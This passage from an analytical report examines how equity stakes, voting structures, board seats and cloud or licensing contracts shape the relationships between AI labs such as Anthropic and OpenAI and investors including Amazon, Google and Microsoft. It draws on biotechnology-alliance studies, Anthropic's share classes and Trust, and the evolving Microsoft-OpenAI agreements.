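The study infers this motive from which investors got a seat, and does not observe any leaks. An investor that already understands a technology may have less need to attend the meetings. The researchers expected overlap to matter more when the firm's patents were more valuable, but did not find this. They did find that overlap mattered more when there were competing alliances, which is harder to explain if investors simply had less need to attend.

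### Whether the stakes improved anything

Most of this evidence is about when companies choose equity, which does not show whether equity makes partnerships safer. If companies choose it for their riskiest partnerships, equity might even look harmful in a simple comparison, because those partnerships would have started out with more problems. To find out whether equity reduces opportunism, researchers need to compare the outcomes of similar partnerships with and without it.

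Allen and Phillips offer partial evidence from 402 stakes of at least 5 percent, bought between 1980 and 1991. In 150 cases, the investor also had an alliance, joint venture or similar agreement with the company. In the three weeks around the announcement, share prices rose 9.1 percent more than expected for companies with such an agreement and 5.5 percent more than expected for the others. The next table shows the companies' median changes from the year before the purchase to the third year after it, compared with similar companies in the same industry. Cash flow and investment are both measured as a share of the company's assets.

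| Companies in which another company bought a stake | Operating cash flow | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance with the investor | +2.1% | +13.3% |
| Alliance with the investor | +21.7% | +58.4% |
| Alliance, in an industry that spends heavily on research or advertising | +36.4% | +68.0% |
| Alliance, in any other industry | +3.0% | +42.7% |

The gains are largest in research-heavy industries with specialised assets, where hold-ups should be most damaging. Allen and Phillips also tested whether the gains came from the investors' money or from their supervision of managers. Companies short of cash should have benefited most from the money, but they improved no more than the rest. Companies with an investor on the board should have benefited most from supervision, but they did no better than the others, and their investment grew less.

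But every company in the sample had a corporate shareholder, so the table can't show whether having one makes a difference among companies with alliances, which is the comparison that matters most here. It shows only that an alliance makes a difference when a company already has a corporate shareholder. Allen and Phillips cite an earlier study that found no significant change in operating performance after strategic alliances, which presumably did not involve large shareholdings, but the companies in that study may have differed in other ways.

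Selection could also account for some of the gains. The companies that formed alliances had beaten comparable stocks by 8.8 percent in the year before the investment, against 1.9 percent for the others, so investors may have chosen partners that were already outperforming. Allen and Phillips also left out any stake held for less than two years, so their table omits partnerships that soured quickly and whose investors sold their shares within that time.

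Fee and colleagues compare relationships with and without equity, using American data from 1988 to 2001. Relationships in which the customer owned part of the supplier lasted significantly longer, and they interpret this as a sign that ownership helps to bond the partners. This is the most direct evidence that a stake might stabilise a partnership. Still, a customer is more likely to invest in a supplier that it already expects to use for years. According to Minnick and Raman (2014), Fee and colleagues also found that customers with a stake were more likely to sit on the supplier's board, so board seats may explain part of the difference.

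A long relationship isn't necessarily fair, either, since a lab that can't afford to switch cloud providers will stay however badly its provider treats it. To measure opportunism directly, researchers would need evidence such as price increases after the partner became dependent, or the investor quietly moving staff and equipment to its own projects.

### What carries over to AI labs

Investments in AI labs are far larger than those in biotechnology alliances. Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic is more than 2,000 times the average stake in Robinson and Stuart's contracts. In Allen and Phillips's alliances, the median company had only 1.3 percent of the assets of its investor, whose executives could easily overlook a fall in the company's value. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is far too large to overlook. For this reason, a stake in an AI lab may restrain the investor more than the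 biotechnology evidence suggests.

But an AI investor has more to gain from exploiting its partner than a drug company does. A drug company mostly sends money to the research firm, whereas Amazon is also Anthropic's supplier and can profit from the prices it charges. Studies of customers that own part of a supplier provide little guidance about a supplier, like Amazon, that owns part of its customer.

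The comparison is also weak where investor and partner compete. Nearly all the stakes Allen and Phillips studied were in companies outside the investor's own narrow industry. Drug companies and biotechnology firms also tend to work on different stages of the same product, whereas Google competes with Anthropic directly. *Safeguarding from the Sharks* provides the closest evidence on investors with conflicting interests, finding that those with many competing alliances received fewer board seats and held smaller stakes. Amazon and Microsoft, which each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, are more like those investors than like an ordinary drug company sponsor.

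The biotechnology studies also provide little evidence about harm to people outside the deal. They examine contract terms, board seats and the performance of the partnership, none of which shows whether a drug hurt patients. Clinical trials are supposed to catch dangerous drugs before they go on sale, whoever owns the shares. Allen and Phillips treat a large rise in investment as a sign that a partnership is working. At an AI lab, the extra money might pay for better safety tests, or for a more dangerous model and an earlier release.

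## Votes, board seats and the limits on investor control

Most biotechnology firms sold shares to drug companies but gave them no board seats. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further, selling their partners very large stakes with almost no say over who runs the lab. Anthropic combines its non-voting Class N stock with a single share that has no claim on profits but carries more votes than all other shares combined.

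An investor with control could push a lab into paying high prices for chips, so withholding control protects the lab in its business dealings with the investor. Control also affects who can delay a product for safety reasons when shareholders would prefer the revenue.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of common stock. Only Classes A and N have a claim on profits, and the other three exist to give particular people votes.

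| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote a share but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
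| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

"General matters" here means anything put to the shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it would be a mistake to add the founders' 50.1 percent to the Trust's majority of the board, because they apply to different votes.

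The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, even if the company issues more stock. A majority of the seven founders directs its votes, so four of them can pass a proposal that almost every other shareholder opposes. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

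Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to donate 80 percent of his or her equity. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say over the controlling vote. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, a founder can lose that say by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The seven founders who will control Anthropic do not include Ben Mann, whom the company still describes as a co-founder (Dina, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

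The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes for the first time, and that the purpose was protection from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

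The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Many companies once used staggered boards to stop hostile takeovers, since a buyer has to win elections in more than one year to replace most of the directors. At Anthropic, a buyer who won all of the shareholder elections would still not control a majority of the board, because the Trust would still choose four of the seven directors.

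Before the listing, under the charter in force in early October 2026, investors holding voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the Trust had four seats. Now the founders' vote normally decides all three seats outside the Trust's control.

### What non-voting partners can still do

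Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, whose voting restriction lasts only as long as they keep the shares. If Amazon sold 100 million of them to an unaffiliated pension fund, the fund would generally receive 100 million Class A votes. While the Class F share exists, those votes would only change how investors divide the 49.9 percent. Once the Class F share is gone, the buyer of a large block could have real influence over three board seats.

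Class N holders do vote where the law requires it. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, even non-voting shareholders get a separate vote on a charter change that would harm the special rights of their class. Amazon and Google together own so much of Class N that they could probably block such a change. This power is narrow, and Delaware's Supreme Court kept it narrow in 2024 when it ruled against holders of non-voting stock in Fox and Snap.

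Delaware also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if they think the directors have failed to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the public purpose. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Amazon could therefore sue the directors for neglecting safety or its own financial interests. A person harmed by the company's AI could not bring this kind of suit without owning shares.

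### The Trust, and who can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 the Trust had four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

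The Trust influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Popular AI reports that Anthropic's registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important company decisions, which could easily be misread as giving the trustees that authority. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic also had to notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust could then try to stop the transfer through the directors it had chosen.

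The Trust's right to fill a majority of the board seats gives it less control when one of those seats is vacant. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break most ties.

Outsiders have long worried about the rules for overriding the Trust. Anthropic had said that stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if large enough supermajorities (required vote shares well above half) agreed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could judge this rule without knowing the thresholds, and that Amazon and Google might own enough of the company to reach them easily.

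In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. From this, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic filed that agreement with its registration statement on 26 October.

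Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees presumably vote on this through Class E, which has no other obvious purpose. If he is right, Amazon and Google are no longer the parties to worry about, since neither has a vote in the founder or employee group.

The list of main points in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, does not give the majority of employees needed to defeat the Trust. If half were enough, a popular chief executive could do it within days, whereas a nine-tenths requirement would let a fairly small group of dissenting employees protect the Trust. Rijo also reports that Class E stock disappears when its holder goes to work for a rival. This stops competitors from collecting votes by hiring Anthropic's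 staff, but it also takes the vote away from anyone who leaves for another lab in protest.

### Caps on what a partner may own

A lab can also cap a partner's ownership stake. In March 2025, the New York Times reported on court documents showing that Google could own at most 15 percent of Anthropic. Google had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

Amazon's limit is harder to understand. Citing exhibits to the October registration statement, Rijo reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12 percent, but Amazon owned 14.6 percent after the listing.

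The two figures are probably based on different share counts. The 14.6 percent is based only on the roughly 13.3 billion shares that exist, whereas the cap may be based on a diluted count, like the one behind Microsoft's 27 percent of OpenAI. Anthropic seems to have used such a count when it put 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund. Lichtenberg puts those shares at about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be about 11.5 percent of that total, just inside the cap.

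This reconciliation is based on arithmetic, not on the wording of Amazon's agreement. Because "about 5 percent" is rounded, the result could be anywhere from 10.3 to 12.6 percent. The cap might instead apply only to voting stock, or it might have ended with the listing.

If the cap does still apply to a diluted count, it would help explain why Amazon has converted only some of its notes, though Technopolis News presents this as Amazon's choice. Converting the rest would give Amazon 3.48 billion shares, about a fifth of 17 billion and far above 12 percent. Under the cap, Amazon would have to sell shares before it could convert all its notes, so it could not actually hold the 23.6 percent stake that full conversion would otherwise produce.

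A cap on a partner's stake keeps the partner from gaining influence gradually, like the limit that stopped Bayer from buying more of Millennium. But it also limits how much the partner loses when it harms the lab, which weakens its incentive to behave well. If the aim is to discourage opportunism, capping non-voting shares seems counterproductive, because it weakens that incentive while removing little control. A cap makes more sense as protection against a partner whose size would give it influence without votes, or as a way to satisfy regulators.

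### OpenAI's Foundation and Microsoft's rights

OpenAI gives control to the nonprofit that founded it rather than to its investors. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, a power OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general at the time of the recapitalization.

The memorandum also strengthened the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has to step in against a decision that management has made or is about to make.

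Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she thinks people in both roles will find it hard not to be dazzled by the possible profits. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano also observes the company's board without a vote.

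As a shareholder, Microsoft has a claim on OpenAI's value and the ordinary shareholder protections of Delaware law, including the right to sue over the balancing duty. It also had considerable bargaining power over the recapitalization, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to replace its existing claim on profits with shares. The two companies negotiated for months. Microsoft could not tell the Foundation whom to appoint, however, and its most valuable rights came from commercial contracts.

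### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 tested this kind of control. The nonprofit's board then controlled a subsidiary whose profits Microsoft had a right to share. Microsoft had promised $13 billion but had no board seat, no vote and no veto over the choice of chief executive.

OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work there. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

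Microsoft could not vote to reverse Altman's firing, so it put pressure on the board by offering to hire OpenAI's staff. Talks about bringing Altman back failed over the weekend, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. By Monday most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men, and the number of signatures soon passed 700. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured employees that it had jobs for all of them. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match their pay.

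Microsoft's computing power made the offer credible. Researchers who leave a leading lab usually lose the thousands of chips they need, but Microsoft owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and could have given the same people the same kind of machines under a different employer. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft to keep its products running. The news site Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the investment took the form of computing power. Microsoft never publicly threatened to withhold the rest, and Nadella said he remained committed to the partnership, but the directors would have known how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

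Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined the board.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified about Altman's removal in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, alleged that they had abandoned the nonprofit's mission, and the case went to trial in 2026. Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology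 officer.

Sutskever also testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. By his account, the directors talked with Anthropic that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and it soon failed. He also recalled Toner saying that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

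If Sutskever is right, the directors knew what their votes entitled them to do but had not worked out who would still be at OpenAI afterwards. Besides offering jobs, Microsoft had at least an informal say in who replaced the directors, although it had no right to appoint any. Messages made public through the lawsuit show Altman discussing possible new directors with Nadella and other Microsoft executives while he negotiated his return.

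It is less clear how much Microsoft's offer changed the outcome. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board never gave them a detailed explanation for dismissing him. The dismissal also put at risk a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some employees would probably have threatened to leave even without Microsoft's offer, but 700 people are much more likely to make that threat together if one employer has promised to hire them all.

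The crisis shows that a partner with money, chips and job openings can defeat a board that holds every vote, but it was not a clean test of whether a board can put safety ahead of profit. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Directors with specific evidence that a product was dangerous might have kept more of the staff on their side.

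### Microsoft's seven months as an observer

When Altman formally returned on 29 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a board observer, who could attend meetings and see confidential papers but could not vote. Microsoft appointed Dee Templeton, one of its vice-presidents, to the role.

The observer seat would have given Microsoft earlier notice of the dismissal that November, but no power to block it. Advance notice is still useful to a company that can prepare a rival offer. An observer could also learn about a competitor's plans, and Microsoft was already developing AI products that competed with OpenAI's. *Safeguarding from the Sharks* found that biotechnology firms were cautious about giving seats to investors whose technology overlapped with their own.

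Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. It told OpenAI that an observer was no longer necessary because the new board had made enough progress. Microsoft probably lost little influence, since OpenAI still needed its data centres and money.

### Whether insulation from investors protects the mission

The argument for shielding a lab from its investors is that safety can be expensive and shareholders may vote against paying for it. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic warns prospective investors in its registration statement that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of Class A stock. If the directors choose a delay that costs Anthropic $5 billion in sales, Amazon and Google can complain or sell their shares, but they cannot replace those directors.

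The same protection applies to a founder who wants to take more risk. Reuters compares Anthropic with Meta, whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls most of the votes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. These outside investors were asking for more caution, and the voting structure let the company ignore them.

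Defenders of special founder shares often point to their financial record. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Shares in companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the difference, since founders with a promising company may be better able to insist on them. Returns also don't measure how a company treats people outside it.

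The Trust leaves Anthropic's founders with less control over their board than Zuckerberg has over Meta's. His votes let him choose Meta's whole board, whereas Anthropic's founders normally decide only three of seven seats. Two directors chosen by the Trust, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. If a decision about a dangerous release reached the board, the Trust's directors could outvote the Amodeis.

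It is uncertain whether a decision to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make that decision. He also called the choice of five trustees a gamble on their character, and noted that the founders had helped to select the first ones. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. None of the four current members made a career in AI safety research, which supports his view. They may still be good at recognising when an executive is misleading them, which was the problem OpenAI's directors thought they had.

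The founders have also gained some influence over the board's other work. Because the Trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, KSL reports. Rijo adds that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares. Those votes matter most if the founders are deadlocked, because the Class A votes then decide how the Class F share votes.

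The older fear was that an outside investor would buy enough stock to abolish the Trust, install managers who cared only about revenue, and sell at a higher price. For now the Class F share prevents this, because no outsider can win a general vote unless the founders agree or are divided. The danger returns when most of the founders have left Founder LLC. Anthropic has planned for that too. Even if someone with no commitment to its mission obtained the Trust's Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public purpose. But those provisions only require directors to balance that purpose against profit, and a new board could weigh the two very differently.

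In the next few years, a challenge to the Trust is more likely to come from inside Anthropic. Suppose the four directors the Trust chose dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute and the other founders wanted him back. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get Sam Altman reinstated. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders to overrule the Trust. That would be more orderly and would not depend on a job offer from Amazon or Google. But the Trust exists so that people with no financial interest in Anthropic choose most of the company's directors, and many of the employees who could overrule it own stock.

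## What each side stands to lose: funding, computing power and licences

Microsoft had no vote on Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, but OpenAI could not run its products without Microsoft's data centres. Amazon and Google also supply computing power to the lab they invest in, and all three investors have signed contracts covering computing power, funding or the sale of AI models. Many of these commitments are harder to leave than a shareholding, which can be sold, because a company that walks away from a contract may still have to pay.

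### Microsoft's licence and the AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, OpenAI agreed to run its systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI also announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft was paying for what OpenAI built on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not for AGI itself, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

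Later deals tied the companies more closely. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020 and promised far more money in 2023, while Azure remained the lab's only cloud provider. OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue and received a share of some of Microsoft's. In January 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy new computing capacity elsewhere, but only after giving Microsoft the first chance to supply it, under a right of first refusal.

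The AGI clause would have ended some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The clause had a public purpose, since it would have left a nonprofit in charge of the most powerful technology, free of a commercial partner's claims. Willison recalls the columnist Matt Levine's 2023 joke that OpenAI would build a benign superintelligence, pay its investors their capped return and say goodbye.

OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI, but a commercial contract needs a more definite test than the one in OpenAI's charter. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the 2023 agreement counted a system as AGI only if it could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test protected the investors' money but had little to do with whether the technology was dangerous. A harmful system that could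 not generate that much profit would have stayed within Microsoft's licence.

### Why the clause was a bargaining weapon

By 2025 Microsoft had built Copilot, its family of AI assistants, largely on OpenAI's models. A declaration of AGI could have cut Microsoft off from every later model while its competitors moved ahead. OpenAI could benefit from this threat without carrying it out, because Microsoft had a reason to make concessions to remove it. Microsoft's financial claim on OpenAI offered little protection, because a stake restrains the company that holds it, and in this case OpenAI was the one able to exploit its partner.

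The threat was limited because OpenAI would have had to show that its systems could earn $100 billion, and Microsoft would probably have sued. A court case about the meaning of AGI could have lasted years, with OpenAI still running on Microsoft's machines. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to the recapitalization, which Microsoft could have withheld.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft each gave up some power over the other. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. Microsoft's licence to models and products was to run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. Microsoft supported the recapitalization and gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion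 of Azure services.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would expire sooner, in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. But "research" did not include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running and adjusting models. Microsoft kept its rights to those, so it could go on offering OpenAI's models even if the two companies' researchers stopped working together. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

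A lot of money still depended on the panel, because the revenue share would end once the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had annual revenue of $50 billion and owed Microsoft 20 percent of it, verification would save OpenAI $10 billion a year. Microsoft would recover about $2.7 billion of that through its 27 percent stake and lose the other $7.3 billion. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute the claim, whatever either company believed about the technology.

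### Amazon's $50 billion and the dispute over Azure

OpenAI soon used its new freedom to make a deal with Microsoft's largest cloud competitor. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, a platform businesses use to build and manage teams of AI agents. OpenAI would also use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's AI chips. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met.

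As part of Amazon's investment deal with OpenAI, OpenAI added $100 billion to its existing AWS contract, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Expands AWS Pact by $100B* (2026). This added commitment is twice the amount Amazon invested in OpenAI's shares.

The conditions on the $35 billion are uncertain. Amazon had until the end of 2028 to pay it, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*. 3DTested, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI might first have to list its shares or reach an AGI milestone. Amazon paid the last instalment in July 2026, while OpenAI was still privately owned, so the actual conditions were probably easier to meet, or Amazon chose not to insist on them.

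Microsoft objected to the cloud part of the deal. The October agreement allowed OpenAI to offer some products on any cloud, but kept its application programming interfaces (APIs), through which customers' software sends requests to its models, on Azure. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to *Microsoft considers legal action over $50b Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal* (The Financial Express, 2026). The dispute was over whether Amazon could host Frontier without giving customers access to OpenAI's models that should have gone through Azure.

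The dispute depended largely on the meaning of "stateless". A stateless API treats each request separately, while a stateful system remembers earlier steps, which an agent needs for a long task. Amazon and OpenAI called their new product a "Stateful Runtime Environment". A Microsoft spokesperson responded by citing a recent joint statement that Azure remained the exclusive provider of stateless OpenAI APIs, as Carey (2026) reports in *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*. A stateful agent still has to call a model, and the companies could disagree about whether each call counted as a stateless request.

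Microsoft reportedly thought that OpenAI's deal with AWS broke the "spirit, if not the letter" of its own agreement with OpenAI, in the words of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership*. If so, this was close to what economists call opportunism, because OpenAI was using a gap in the contract to take business to a competitor. In public, Microsoft said it was confident that OpenAI would meet its obligations, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026).

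Microsoft did not take legal action, as Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, and its stake in OpenAI may have been one reason. The deal threatened Microsoft's cloud sales but brought $50 billion into a company of which it owned about 27 percent, and a lawsuit could have put that money at risk. But Microsoft may also have preferred to settle because its contract was weakly worded.

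### The April 2026 agreement

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI ended their dispute by rewriting their contract. Microsoft announced that OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share.

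OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The rate is still 20 percent, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The companies did not announce the size of the cap, which Particle News puts at $38 billion.

| Term | 2019 to January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
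| OpenAI's purchases of computing power | Azure only, then a right of first refusal for Microsoft | Any provider, plus another $250 billion from Azure | Any provider, with Azure as the primary one |
| Sale of OpenAI's products on other clouds | Heavily restricted | Some products, but not APIs until AGI | All products |
| Microsoft's licence | Technology developed before AGI | Models and products to 2032, exclusive until AGI | Models and products to 2032, not exclusive |
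| Revenue share | Both companies paid | Until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI alone pays, to 2030, up to a cap |
| Who could declare AGI | OpenAI, reportedly under a $100 billion profit test | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | No longer affects payments |

Willison concludes from the wording about technical progress that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. That is certainly true of the payments. In April, however, the companies did not mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the panel might still have a role in those rights.

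OpenAI gave up its strongest threat in return for a limit on what it owes and the freedom to sell anywhere. In exchange for its exclusivity, Microsoft gained payments that continue even if AGI is declared. Neither company now has much financial reason to argue about whether a model counts as AGI, which should make an honest public assessment easier. But the public also lost the original clause, which reserved AGI for an organisation with a charitable mission. Since October 2025, Microsoft has had a commercial licence to AGI on much the same terms as any other model.

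If the cap on OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft is $38 billion and counts only payments made after April 2026, OpenAI will reach it after $190 billion of revenue. After that, further sales by OpenAI will benefit Microsoft only through its shares in OpenAI and OpenAI's cloud bills. The shares will therefore influence Microsoft's behaviour more later in the decade than they do now.

### How much Microsoft depends on OpenAI

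Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to 30 June 2026 (Prior 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). On that date OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months of that revenue at the year's average rate. In the next quarter, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

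The dependence is greater within Microsoft's AI business. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis of company filings that attributes about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Foley reports that OpenAI also accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion.

These figures overstate what Microsoft would lose in a split. They are revenue, not profit, and Microsoft has not disclosed how much it spends to serve OpenAI. Microsoft could also rent the same machines to someone else, but it might struggle to find another customer of that size, especially if OpenAI left because demand for AI had collapsed. Microsoft therefore has good reason to want OpenAI to survive, apart from the shares it owns.

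Foley quotes two analysts who read the April agreement differently. Wes Miller expects it to distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in, and sees it as an admission that neither company is clearly in the lead any more. David Berry thinks both companies benefit from relying less on a single partner, but he points out that Microsoft, which already works with Anthropic, can choose the best models on the market, while OpenAI has to keep producing them to attract cloud providers. Berry's comparison is plausible for Microsoft's business of selling AI models, but Microsoft cannot so easily replace OpenAI as a data-centre customer.

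### Anthropic's bills

Anthropic has promised to pay its three cloud partners at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the computing power. The minimum is $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The contracts last until 2033 for Google and Microsoft and 2036 for Amazon. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference.

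*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end any of these three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft never delivers the capacity. These terms work much like the bond in Williamson's example of the buyer and the component supplier, because a supplier can build data centres knowing that cancelling would be expensive for its customer.

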